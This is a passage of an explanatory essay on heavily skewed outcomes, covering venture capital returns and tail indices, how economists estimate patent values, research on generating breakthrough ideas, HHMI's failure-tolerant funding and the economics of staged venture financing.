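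Cambridge Associates' evidence against the "ten deals" belief is fairly strong, since each year's top 100 investments together included 1,211 different companies over the 18 years. But many of the gains it counted were still unrealised, and it has a commercial reason to tell clients that good investments exist outside a few famous firms.

### Money going in and money coming out

Venture investors have recently put an unusual share of their money into a few companies, most of them in AI. The *Yearbook* (2026) of NVCA, the US venture industry's trade association, reports that investment totaled $320 billion in 2025 and that 30% of it went to ten companies. Deals of $100 million or more made up 3.2% of all deals but 67% of the money. AI companies received 65.4% of the money, up from 10.1% in 2015. The law firm Fenwick (2026) reports that AI companies' share reached a record in early 2026.

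These figures measure how much investors put in, while Horsley Bridge's finding that 6% of investments produced 60% of returns measures how much they got back. If the ten companies that received 30% of the money return 30% of the proceeds, their investors will earn the same average return per dollar as investors in the other companies. The winners in Horsley Bridge's records had received slightly less money per investment than the others. Their returns were large because investors had paid little for shares that later became very valuable.

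Investing at a higher valuation makes a high multiple harder to reach. A company worth $5 million has to grow to $50 million to return 10x, while a company worth $300 billion has to grow to $3 trillion. A large investment in an established AI company may still earn a good profit, possibly more in dollars than any early investment, but it is unlikely to return the high multiples that create a heavy tail.

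The total for AI also includes some money that returns to the investor as revenue. A cloud computing company may invest in an AI developer that then spends much of the money on the same company's computing services. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of the value of AI deals involves arrangements like this. Investors other than venture funds, including hedge funds, government investment funds and corporations, supplied at least $80 billion of the year's total.

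Exit values come closer to measuring returns, and they are concentrated too. In 2025, 49 of the 1,463 exits were stock market listings, and these accounted for $105.2 billion of the $217.1 billion in total exit value. But exit value is not profit, because a company that sells for $10 billion may have raised most of that amount from investors.

Returns on recent AI investments are mostly still unknown. In 2025, 17 unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) went public, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). NVCA counts another 859 that remained private, with a combined estimated value of $4.34 trillion, about 20 times the value of that year's exits. Their final returns could be more or less skewed than those of earlier decades, depending on which of them sell for at least their estimated value.

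### How heavy the tail is

Neumann collected 16 estimates of the exponent on his blog Reaction Wheel. Converted to tail indices, they run from 0.68 to 1.27, and 14 of them are below 1, where the mean is infinite. Here are some of them:

| Data | Tail index k |
|---|---|
| Investments by funds under $100 million | 0.68 |
| North American angel investments | 0.8 |
| Correlation Ventures financings | 0.88 |
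| Investments by funds above $1 billion | 0.89 |
| British angel investments | 0.97 |
| Valuations of unicorns | 1.13 |
| Investments by funds of $500 million to $1 billion | 1.27 |

The 16 estimates are less independent and less precise than they appear in the list. Neumann calculated many of them from summary charts, without the underlying data, and put the error in those at plus or minus 0.1 to 0.2. Some concern revenue growth or company valuations instead of returns. Five come from a single investor's records, split by fund size. Levine (2014) notes in *Some more data on Venture outcomes* that those records cover only companies that had exited, and that the investor considered its funds better than average.

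A more serious problem is where the power law begins. Neumann's model covers all returns above 1x, so its estimate depends heavily on the many investments that returned only a few times the money. But whether the mean is infinite depends on the largest returns. Correlation's data allow a rough check, because Levine and LifeSciVC together give the share of financings above several multiples. The tail index k between two multiples is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the multiples. From 10x to 20x, for example, the share falls from 4% to 1.5%, so k is ln(4/1.5)/ln(2), or about 1.4.

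| Return | Share of financings at or above it | Tail index k since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 35% | |
| 5x | 10% | 0.8 |
| 10x | 4% | 1.3 |
| 20x | 1.5% | 1.4 |
| 50x | About 0.33% | 1.6 |

The value of k rises with the multiple, and above 5x it is always higher than 1. If one power law covered all returns above 1x, k would be the same in every row. Neumann's 0.88 for the same data therefore combines a shallow slope at low multiples with a steeper one at high multiples, and it gives little reason to think the mean is infinite.

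A lognormal distribution would produce the rise in k, but so could a power law that starts at around 5x, combined with rounding and chance. Only about 70 financings returned more than 50x, and some of those may have been rounds in the same company.

The shares of money returned also point to a k above 1. In Horsley Bridge's records, the top 6% of investments returned 60% of the total, which under a pure power law implies a k of about 1.2. In the data of Kerr and colleagues, the top 6% returned 50%, which implies a k of about 1.3. These estimates are rough because the formula ignores failures and assumes an unlimited sample. Othman's estimate of 1.3 falls in the same range, though he gives no margin of error.

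Returns are strongly skewed in every dataset, whatever the tail index. The evidence leans towards a finite mean but doesn't settle the question, because there are so few very large returns. Even if k lies between 1.2 and 1.7, as most estimates from larger returns suggest, the size of the best return is still quite uncertain. Among 1,000 investments in the power-law range, the best would typically return about 58 times the minimum at k = 1.7 and about 316 times at k = 1.2.

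## How unequal the values of patents are

A startup gets a price when it is sold or lists its shares, but most patents never get one. Gambardella (2021), in *The functions of patents in our societies*, points out that only a small percentage of patents change hands and that these are not typical. Their prices also depend partly on how badly each side wants the deal. Economists therefore estimate the value of patents indirectly, mostly in four ways. The top tenth of patents hold about half of the total value or more by three of these methods. The fourth, counting citations, suggests much smaller differences, probably because citations are a poor measure of monetary value.

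### Four ways to estimate a patent's value

The most direct way to measure a patent's value is to ask its owner or inventor for the lowest price at which they would have sold it. Owners and inventors know the patent well but may overrate it. *Private and social functions of patents* (Gambardella, 2023) reports that in PatVal, a large European survey, inventors' answers were not very different from those of the managers who developed the same inventions. This suggests that inventors' pride in their work doesn't inflate their answers much, though inventors and managers could share the same optimism. Surveys also tend to include too many important patents, which raises the average.

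The second method estimates a patent's value from whether its owner keeps paying the renewal fees. In many countries the fee rises as a patent ages, and an owner who stops paying shows that another year of protection was worth less than the fee. If 60 of 100 owners pay a fee of €500 and only 40 pay once it rises to €800, about 20 of the patents were probably worth between €500 and €800 a year.

Renewal records cover nearly every patent, but they contain little information about how much the most valuable ones are worth. Keeping a German patent from 1977 in force for its full term cost DM 16,075. An owner would pay that whether the patent was worth DM 50,000 or DM 1 billion, so researchers have to assume a shape for the upper part of the distribution. Estimating values from renewals also requires assuming that owners decide rationally whether to renew.

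Vigil and Zhang (2020), in *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, collected the main renewal studies for use in patent lawsuits. In Ariel Pakes's 1986 study, the top 10% of patents held 47% of the value in Germany, 56% in the United Kingdom and 69% in France. For drug patents, Vigil and Zhang calculate a top-10% share of 55% from Schankerman's 1998 study of French patents, while Deng's 2011 study of European patents gives 85%. Some of this gap may come from the different countries and years, but some probably comes from the models, since renewal fees are little guide to how much the most valuable patents are worth.

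Citations are the third measure. A patent lists relevant earlier patents, so researchers can count how many later patents cite each one. The counts are easy to collect, but older patents have had more time to gather citations. Sanditov (2005), in the preliminary draft *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories*, also notes that patent examiners and attorneys add many of the citations, so an inventor may never have heard of a patent that their own patent cites.

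The fourth method looks at what happens to a company's share price when it receives a patent. Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman applied it to 1.8 million US patents in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017). As Vigil and Zhang describe it, the calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the company's share return over three days, starting on the day the patent is issued, and subtract the return of the whole market.
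2. Estimate how much of the remainder is due to the patent, since share prices also move for unrelated reasons.
3. Multiply that part by the company's total market value.

For example, if a patent raises the share price of a $10 billion company by 0.1%, the patent's estimated value is $10 million. The method leaves out private companies, universities and individual inventors. If a company receives several patents on the same day, it's also impossible to tell from the share price which of them mattered.

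Kogan and his co-authors estimated that the median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, far more than the median of about €400,000 in the PatVal survey. According to Gambardella, they suggest that public companies may own better patents and that investors may include the value of future patents that build on the new one. Vigil and Zhang used an updated version of the data, which runs to 2019, and found that the top 10% of patents held between 52% and 60% of the value, depending on the field. Value was less concentrated than in the surveys, perhaps because the method doesn't reliably separate a company's good patents from its worthless ones.

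### German patents from 1977

The best-known survey covers German patents filed in 1977 whose owners paid every renewal fee until the patents expired in 1995. *Exploring the tail of patented invention value distributions* (Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel, 1997) uses it to study the most valuable patents in detail.

The survey asked owners for the smallest amount they would have accepted for the patent if they had known in 1980 how much profit the invention would bring. They were to assume an independent buyer who would use the patent fully. With this hindsight, owners were estimating what their patents had turned out to be worth. They chose from several ranges, the highest being above DM 50 million.

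Five of the 772 patents of German origin fell into that highest range, and Gambardella reports that they held 54% of the total value. One of them was worth around DM 1 billion. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) reports that the top 10% of the patents held 88% of the value. Vigil and Zhang quote 84% for the same patents from another paper by Scherer and Harhoff.

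Even these figures understate how unequal patent values are, because the survey left out every patent that its owner abandoned early. If only one patent in ten lasted the full term and the rest were worthless, the top 10% of the surveyed patents would be the top 1% of all patents, and they would still hold 88% of the value.

Of the three distributions that Harhoff and his co-authors fitted to the values, the lognormal fitted best. The others were a power law and the Singh-Maddala distribution, a more flexible curve with three parameters. Scherer and colleagues found that the tail steepened at higher values, as a lognormal's does. Its index rose from 0.42 across all the patents to 0.87 among the 81 most valuable ones with detailed interview data.

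Scherer and colleagues also found some support for the random monthly growth that produces a lognormal. They followed the shares of 53 technology companies that had gone public in the mid-1980s. The monthly changes were close to random, and only four companies showed a clear upward trend beyond the market's. The differences between the companies also widened with time, as random growth would produce. Among the 13 most valuable companies, the tail index fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995.

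But the tail can also steepen when the underlying values come from a power law, so the steepening is weaker evidence for a lognormal than it looks. Scherer and colleagues generated 200 artificial patent values from a pure power law. They then let each patent raise or lower the value of its neighbours, as related patents can in practice, which made the tail steepen clearly.

### Eight datasets compared

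Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on inventions and innovative companies. The top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the returns, a skew strong enough that they thought even large portfolios would remain risky. Here are the datasets, with figures from Scherer and colleagues:

| Data | Number of cases | Share held by the top 10% | Tail index, roughly the top quarter |
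|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, survey | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents of US origin, survey | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Royalties on Harvard patents, 1977–1995 | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Royalties on patents of six US universities, 1991–1994 | 350–466 a year | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Startup investments, Venture Economics | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startup investments, Horsley-Keogh | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
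| Companies that went public 1983–1986 | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Drugs launched in the US in the 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| Drugs launched in the US 1980–1984 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

The two groups of drugs count as one dataset. The university rows count bundles of patents that companies licensed together.

The tail indices are less reliable than the shares. Scherer and colleagues estimated them by fitting straight lines on logarithmic scales, a method that Clauset and colleagues warn against, and they had only 13 companies for the estimate on companies that went public. The top quarter of a venture portfolio also includes many modest successes, which lower the index. If the startup investments followed a pure power law, the shares of 59% and 62% would imply a k of about 1.3, in line with the more recent venture data.

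The values of patents are more unequal than those of startups or drugs in every row of the table. Scherer and colleagues suggest that this is because a patent usually covers a small piece of technology, while many products combine several patents. A product that combines ten patents averages out some of the differences between their values. So the measured inequality depends partly on what counts as one attempt.

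The drug figures probably understate the skew because they leave out compounds that never reached the market and assume that every drug earns the same profit margin, although the best sellers may earn more. A later group of 110 drugs, launched in the US between 1988 and 1992, was slightly more concentrated. *The Distribution of Sales Revenues from Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Grabowski and Vernon, 2000) found that the top 10% of these drugs accounted for 56% of sales, including forecast sales.

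Leaving out a single company can greatly change the measured return on the public companies. An investor who put $1,000 into each of the 110 would have had $534,580 by the end of 1995, about 7% more than from the same investment in the NASDAQ index. But the original search for companies missed Microsoft, in which $1,000 would have grown to $129,958. With Microsoft included, the portfolio would have beaten the index by about 31%.

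Uncertainty about whether a project will succeed does not seem enough to create such differences. Scherer and colleagues took success rates from an older study of research projects at 16 large companies. On average, 57% of the projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market and 74% of those earned an adequate return. The researchers simulated 156 companies whose chances at each stage varied around these averages but whose inventions all had the same potential profit. The top 10% received only 24% of the profits. More detailed simulations suggest that potential profits must also be very unequal, with some inventions aimed at far more valuable opportunities than others.

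### Why citations understate the differences

*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) compared the tails of citation counts and monetary values. The citation data came from the European and US patent offices and from an older study of CT scanners. The value data came from surveys of Dutch and British patents and from Harvard's licence income. The tail index was between 3 and 5 for citations but only about 0.7 for values.

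The distribution is far more unequal at k = 0.7 than at k = 4. At k = 4, patents with ten times as many citations are 10,000 times rarer, and the top 1% receive about 3% of all citations in the tail. At k = 0.7, patents worth ten times as much are only five times rarer, and the average value would be infinite if the power law had no upper limit.

Suppose that citations ranked patents perfectly by value, and that value rose as some power b of the number of citations. The tail index of value would then be the tail index of citations divided by b. With tail indices of 4 for citations and 0.7 for value, b would have to be about 5.7, so a patent with twice as many citations would be worth about 50 times as much. Real citations rank patents much less accurately, so the calculation only illustrates how far apart the two tail indices are.

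Patents can differ more in monetary value than in citations because every citation counts the same, whether it comes from a worthless patent or one that earns billions, and a patent can't receive more citations than there are later patents. A patent on a successful drug may bring in billions even if few later inventors build on it. Researchers can use citations to pick out patents that are likely to be important, but not to measure how much more the best ones are worth.

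### The far end of the tail

A tail index of 0.7 implies an infinite average, which seems to contradict the finding that a lognormal fits best, because a lognormal always has a finite average. Silverberg and Verspagen agree that the values look lognormal overall, but argue that the tail is heavier than a lognormal's. Sanditov attributes the disagreement to where each study starts the tail. Harhoff and his co-authors included everything above DM 23,000, barely more than the renewal fees, while Silverberg and Verspagen used statistical methods to choose a starting point.

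A later survey, InnoS&T, allows another check. It asked inventors in 20 European countries, Israel, Japan and the US about European patent applications first filed between 2003 and 2005, and it valued patents together if they covered parts of the same invention. Gambardella fitted a lognormal to the 15,311 answers, with a mean of about €10.5 million and a median of about €590,000. The table compares the answers with what that lognormal predicts:

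| Value above | Share of answers | Share under the lognormal | Tail index k since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 35% | 41% | |
| €10 million | 12% | 12% | 0.48 |
| €100 million | 3.4% | 1.6% | 0.54 |
| €300 million | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.58 |

The lognormal fits well at €10 million but predicts fewer than a third of the values above €300 million. Gambardella's curve includes a correction for German inventors, but a lognormal fitted to the uncorrected answers gives nearly the same predictions. The tail index rises slightly with value, as it would under a lognormal, but stays well below 1. In the venture data, it was already above 1 for returns of more than 5x.

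This supports Silverberg and Verspagen if the inventors' answers are accurate. About 275 of them chose the highest range, so their inventions alone would be worth more than €80 billion. Gambardella multiplied the average value per patent by the number of applications from European companies and got about €250 billion a year, twice what those companies spent on research and development. He reads this as a high return on research, but it could mean that inventors overestimated their best patents. Groups of many related patents were also more likely to enter the sample than single patents, which would raise the values further.

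The evidence for a very heavy tail is therefore stronger for patents than for startups, but it relies more on opinion. Royalties, which are actual payments, also suggest a very heavy tail, with tail indices of 0.61 to 0.71 in the university data. However, universities license only some of their patents, and the Harvard figure comes from only 30 bundles.

### What counts as value

The four methods also measure different things. Suppose an invention would earn its owner €10 million with a patent but only €7 million without one, because rivals would copy it. The patent itself is then worth €3 million. Renewal fees reflect only that €3 million, since an owner who lets the patent lapse can still use the invention.

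Survey answers are harder to interpret. An owner who sells a patent must pay the buyer to keep using the invention, so the lowest price the owner would accept should cover both the profits from the invention and the value of the protection. Scherer and Harhoff read their survey this way, which helps explain why surveys give higher values than renewal fees. Gambardella's 2021 paper treats the answers to the later surveys as the value of the patent right alone, while the 2023 version includes the value of the invention. Since economists have read the question both ways, the inventors who answered it probably also differed in how they read it.

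Both amounts are private values, or what the patent or invention is worth to its owner. Its social value is what it is worth to everyone, including customers who pay less than the product is worth to them and other inventors who learn from it. None of the four methods measures social value in money, so we largely don't know how skewed it is. Citations come closest because they record some of the later inventions that built on a patent, but not how much good those inventions did.

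A patent's social value can be far higher than its private value, but it can also be lower. Hall and Harhoff (2012), in *Recent Research on the Economics of Patents*, explain that a patent can slow later inventions or make them more expensive, because new inventions build on old ones. They also describe companies that take out patents they don't use, solely to disadvantage a competitor. Such a patent may be worth millions to its owner while leaving everyone else worse off.

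## Where breakthrough inventions come from

When a few patents account for most of the value, a company can profit from its research even if most projects fail. Its best idea must be excellent, but the quality of the others matters much less. This affects how many ideas the company should generate, how unusual they should be and how long it should wait for results.

### The quality of the best idea

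In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) contrast innovation with manufacturing. A manufacturer would rather make 100 good units than one exceptional unit and 99 that it has to scrap, but an organisation looking for a new product would usually prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 decent ones.

They treat ideas as random draws from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best idea then depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and their variance. For example, suppose that one designer's ideas average 5 points with a standard deviation of 1, while another's average 4 points with a standard deviation of 2. If both sets of ideas follow a normal distribution, the best ones score as follows:

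| Ideas from each designer | Expected best, steady designer | Expected best, erratic designer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The steady designer is the better choice for up to three ideas, and the erratic one for four or more.

This assumes that the company can recognise the best idea, an ability that Girotra and his co-authors count as a fourth factor. If the company picked one of the erratic designer's 100 ideas at random, it would get 4 points on average, and the steady designer would be the better choice again.

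### Working alone before working together

Girotra and colleagues tested two ways of generating ideas on 44 students from a product design course. In the team version, four students worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid version, the four worked alone for ten minutes and then together for 20. Every student tried both versions, proposing sports products in one and products for student rooms in the other. Each group also chose its five best ideas.

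The students produced 443 ideas. A separate panel of 41 business students rated the ideas' business value from 1 to 10, with at least 20 ratings for each idea.

| Result | Hybrid | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 28.5 | 11.8 |
| Average business value of all ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 |
| Average of the five highest-rated ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 |
| Average of the five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 |

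The hybrid groups' advantage was about three times as large among the top five ideas as among all ideas. Some of that may be luck in the ratings, since the panel is more likely to overrate at least one idea when a group has more of them. The hybrid groups did better because they produced more ideas and better ones on average. The results on variance in quality were inconclusive.

Most of the advantage disappeared when the groups chose their favourites. The hybrid groups ranked their ideas slightly more accurately than the teams did, but the correlation with the panel's ranking was below 0.2 for both. The ideas that the hybrid groups chose had no more business value than their average idea. But when 88 potential customers rated how likely they were to buy the products, the hybrid groups' choices scored 0.32 points higher.

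The teams in this experiment built on previous ideas more often, but the ideas built on earlier ones were no better than the others, and by one measure they were worse. This result does not support the argument, often made for brainstorming, that people in a team improve on each other's ideas. Similar ideas also tend to be of similar quality, which reduces the benefit of having many of them.

The experiment did not include people who worked alone throughout, and proposing consumer products for half an hour is very different from doing years of research. Still, it suggests that an organisation can lose most of the benefit of extra ideas if it chooses badly among them.

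### Unfamiliar combinations

Many inventions combine things that already exist. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. The paper also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of US patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades.

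*Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search* (Fleming, 2001) argues that technological uncertainty comes from inventors working with unfamiliar components and combinations. These experiments lead to inventions that are less useful on average but vary more in usefulness, so they can produce both failures and breakthroughs. An unfamiliar combination is therefore a poor choice for someone with a single attempt, but it may be a good one for someone who can make many attempts and keep the best.

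However, new combinations don't always lower the average usefulness of inventions. *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention* (Arts and Veugelers, 2015) studied 26 years of US biotechnology patents. It found that combining familiar components for the first time raised average usefulness and the chance of a breakthrough, and reduced the chance of failure. The two findings are compatible if the main risk comes from components that inventors don't understand well. In that case, inventors can be original without many more failures by combining well-understood parts in new ways. Biotechnology may also differ from other fields.

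### Lone inventors and teams

*Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (Singh and Fleming, 2010) finds that collaboration makes very poor inventions less likely and extreme successes more likely. The paper attributes the first effect to stricter selection of ideas. The second occurs because people with different knowledge can combine more things. These findings support the popular image of the lone inventor as someone who fails often, but not the belief that people working alone produce more of the best inventions.

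*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* argues that whether teams outperform lone inventors depends on how far the invention can be divided into separate parts, and that earlier research ignored this.

Singh and Fleming's result is compatible with the brainstorming experiment, in which working alone first gave better results. Both versions of the experiment used the same number of people and minutes, but patent records don't show how much work went into each invention. Suppose a team of four has a 2% chance of a breakthrough and a lone inventor has a 1% chance. The team does better per invention, but four lone inventors working separately have almost a 4% chance that at least one of them succeeds. So a research manager can't tell from the patent evidence how to divide a fixed number of people.

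### Growth without a power law

Economists have examined whether the quality of ideas follows a power law, as breakthroughs might suggest, by asking what kind of ideas could keep an economy growing at a steady percentage rate.

In Samuel Kortum's 1997 model, as Jones describes it, each idea is a random draw and the economy uses only the best one. The largest of K draws from a power law with tail exponent k grows in proportion to K^(1/k), so if k is 2 and the total number of ideas grows by 4% a year, productivity grows by about 2% a year. Kortum argued that steady growth needs a power law, at least for the best ideas. With a thin-tailed distribution, each doubling in the number of ideas improves the best one by about the same amount, so percentage growth fades towards zero.

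Jones shows that thin-tailed ideas are enough if the number of candidates grows much faster. His model treats ideas as recipes:

1. There are N ingredients, and a recipe can include or leave out each of them, which gives 2^N possible recipes.
2. The quality of each recipe is a separate draw from a thin-tailed distribution. In the simplest case, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), so the average recipe has a quality of 1.
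3. The best recipe typically lies near the point where the expected number of better ones equals one, so 2^N × e^(−x) = 1.
4. Solving for x gives N × ln(2), or about 0.69 × N.

The quality of the best recipe is therefore proportional to the number of ingredients:

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Typical quality of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 14 |
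| 40 | About 1 trillion | 28 |
| 80 | About 1.2 trillion trillion | 55 |

If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, so does the quality of the best recipe. If recipe quality is normally distributed instead, growth is half as fast but still steady. With a power law or even a lognormal distribution, growth would accelerate without limit when the number of recipes rises this quickly.

The two models differ in how often someone finds a new best idea. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1/K, whatever the distribution. In Kortum's model, the number of new ideas each year is a constant percentage of K, so the number of record-breaking ideas a year stays constant. In Jones's model, the number of recipes grows by a larger percentage each year, so records become more frequent, but each is a smaller improvement.

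Kortum's prediction matched the patent data available to him, since US inventors received roughly 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the figure had risen to 186,000. Changes in patent law could explain some of that rise, so Jones also looked at breakthrough patents, which researchers identified as those whose text was new compared with earlier patents and related to later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over a century, though not as smoothly as Jones's model predicts. It was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980 and then rose about eightfold by 2002, partly because of computing. Jones considers the evidence more consistent with his model than with Kortum's but wants better measures of ideas.

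A harder question is how researchers could evaluate so many recipes. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations are like chicken ice cream. Researchers may be able to discard these at a glance, much as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves. The model therefore depends on researchers selecting recipes accurately. The students in the brainstorming experiment could barely identify their own best ideas, but they had only five minutes and far less experience than a grandmaster.

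Jones accepts that his model also fails to explain why companies differ so much in productivity. With 80 ingredients, the best recipe has a quality of about 55, and the second best averages only one point lower, a gap of less than 2%. Under a power law with k = 1.3, the best draw is typically about 1.7 times the second best.

A breakthrough far above the average doesn't prove that the quality of single ideas follows a power law. In Jones's model, the winning recipe is 55 times as good as the average one even though the distribution has a thin tail. Very unequal patent values don't prove it either, because when the payoff is convex, a 2% lead in quality can earn nearly the whole market.

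Making more attempts helps much less when ideas are thin-tailed than when they follow a power law. In Jones's simplest case, going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 raises the typical best result only from 6.9 to 9.2, whereas under a power law with k = 1.3 it rises sixfold. If ideas are thin-tailed, an inventor gains more from finding new ingredients and quickly rejecting bad combinations than from testing more recipes at the old pace.

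### Funding that tolerates failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of US medical research, to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, and later wrote that failure would have ended his NIH funding. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting techniques.

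One success is little evidence of how often such gambles succeed. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two groups of scientists with different funding. They started from a model by Manso in which the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. People who could lose their funding after one bad year have reason to stick to methods that already work.

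The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research charity, comes close to this model. It usually appoints scientists for five years and renews their appointments at least once. The first review is lenient, and scientists who fail a review get two more years of funding. Because HHMI funds people rather than projects, scientists can change direction when an approach fails. A standard NIH grant often lasts three years and pays for a specific project with results agreed in advance. The funding stops if the NIH doesn't renew the grant.

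HHMI's decisions matched its stated policy. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% of the remaining ones at the second. Scientists who had published more were no more likely to pass the first review but were more likely to pass the second.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists whom the HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. A comparison with ordinary scientists would have been unfair, because the HHMI picks people who are already very successful. The researchers instead used 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who still depended on grants from the NIH and other funders. The comparison had four steps:

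1. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, type of laboratory and personal characteristics.
2. They removed four HHMI scientists whose records were too strong to match and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment. That left 69 and 348.
3. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists.
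4. They compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

The estimated effects were largest for the most cited papers:

| Papers, by citations | Estimated effect of HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |
| Bottom 25% | +17%, not distinguishable from zero |

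Publishing more explains only part of the increase in top papers, because the share of papers in the top 1% also rose by about 40%. The size of the increase is uncertain. Based on the standard error, the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the number of top 1% papers is roughly 23% to 215%.

The HHMI scientists also had about 35% more flops, which the researchers defined as papers cited less than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. Azoulay and his co-authors argue that this is hard to explain if the HHMI had merely chosen rising stars, who should have had fewer flops. However, a scientist who publishes more papers will usually have more flops even if each paper is no riskier. Without the before-and-after comparison, the estimated increase is about 25% for all papers and 31% to 37% for flops, so the chance that any one paper flopped rose by less than a tenth.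 These figures leave out failed experiments that never led to a paper, so the true failure rate may have risen more.

There is better evidence that the scientists explored new topics. The keywords on their papers overlapped with those on their earlier work about 10% less than the prize winners' did, and a wider range of journals cited their papers. NIH reviewers also gave their grant applications worse scores, although the scientists may have put less effort into the applications because they already had HHMI money.

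The two groups had similar output for about three years after the appointments, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder that judged the programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference.

### How far the evidence supports open-ended work

The HHMI scientists also had more money, and Azoulay and his co-authors acknowledge that these scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. Larger budgets may therefore explain some of the extra breakthroughs. The HHMI's judges may also have spotted people who were about to explore new topics anyway, which no comparison based on past records can rule out. The programme combined long funding, freedom, lenient reviews and expert feedback, so the study can't show which of these mattered most.

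Other research the paper cites supports the same conclusion. Lerner and Wulf found that companies that paid their research heads more in long-term rewards produced more heavily cited patents, while short-term rewards had no such relationship. Tian and Wang found that startups were more innovative when their venture investors tolerated failure. These are associations and don't establish cause. For example, innovative companies may attract patient investors.

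*Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines more than 100,000 NIH grants from 1980 to 2015. The NIH renewed riskier grants less often, whether the researchers measured risk by extreme results or by how far scientists had moved from their earlier work. This supports the claim that ordinary reviews discourage exploration, but it doesn't show how many breakthroughs were lost.

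The HHMI study is the strongest evidence here for giving capable people an open-ended mandate. The scientists could choose their own goals and had more time, but they stayed at their universities, and the HHMI still set their budgets and review dates and could end their appointments. The study therefore supports loose limits on goals and time, but it did not test removing the limit on the amount at stake.

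It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI agents. Manso's model concerns people who avoid risky work because they could lose pay or their job if it fails. An AI agent has no career to protect, so tolerating its failures might not change what it tries. Patience could still help if the best results take a long time, because a developer who stops every slow run would miss them.

The US energy research agency ARPA-E combines ambitious research with closer supervision. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know When to Fold 'Em*, describe how its managers revise or end projects at milestones, much as venture investors release money in stages. This limits the money lost on a failing project and gives managers an option besides continuing it unchanged or ending it. But the practice alone doesn't show that closer supervision leads to more breakthroughs than HHMI's more patient approach.

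The two approaches conflict most when early results predict later ones poorly. A milestone that required more top papers within three years would have ended the HHMI programme before its benefits appeared. A milestone can instead test whether the main technical obstacle looks possible to overcome. Capecchi's project would have passed such a test after four years, long before anyone could know how valuable the technique would become.

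## How venture investors limit what each bet can lose

Venture investors rarely fund a startup all at once. They use staged financing, releasing each instalment only if the results so far justify it, much as ARPA-E does with research projects. Together with limited liability and a few contract terms, this keeps the loss on most failures small without limiting what a startup can earn or how ambitious its founders can be.

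### Why investors pay to learn

Kerr and colleagues argue that a startup is an experiment. Often the only way to find out whether a new product or business model will succeed is to pay for an attempt. In 1999 the venture firms Sequoia Capital and Kleiner Perkins each put $12.5 million into Google, although Yahoo and AltaVista already dominated online search and other investors had turned Google down. Sequoia's stake was worth more than $4 billion, or 320 times its investment, by the time the firm sold it in 2005.

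An example shows why paying to learn can be worthwhile. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 5% chance of being worth $150 million. Otherwise it is worth nothing. The project is worth $7.5 million on average, so funding it loses an average of $2.5 million.

Now suppose that the first $1 million pays for a test, which 20% of such projects pass. Projects that pass have a 25% chance of success, and those that fail have none. The investor pays the other $9 million only after a pass:

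1. After a pass, the average payoff is 25% of $150 million, or $37.5 million. Subtracting the $9 million still to pay leaves $28.5 million.
2. Only 20% of projects pass, so before the test this opportunity is worth $5.7 million.
3. Subtracting the $1 million cost of the test leaves an average gain of $4.7 million.

The project still has a 5% chance of success, and success is still worth $150 million. The investor gains only by saving $9 million in the 80% of cases where the project fails the test:

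| Outcome | Chance | Result if paid all at once | Result if paid in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 80% | −$10 million | −$1 million |
| Passes, then fails | 15% | −$10 million | −$10 million |
| Succeeds | 5% | +$140 million | +$140 million |
| Average | | −$2.5 million | +$4.7 million |
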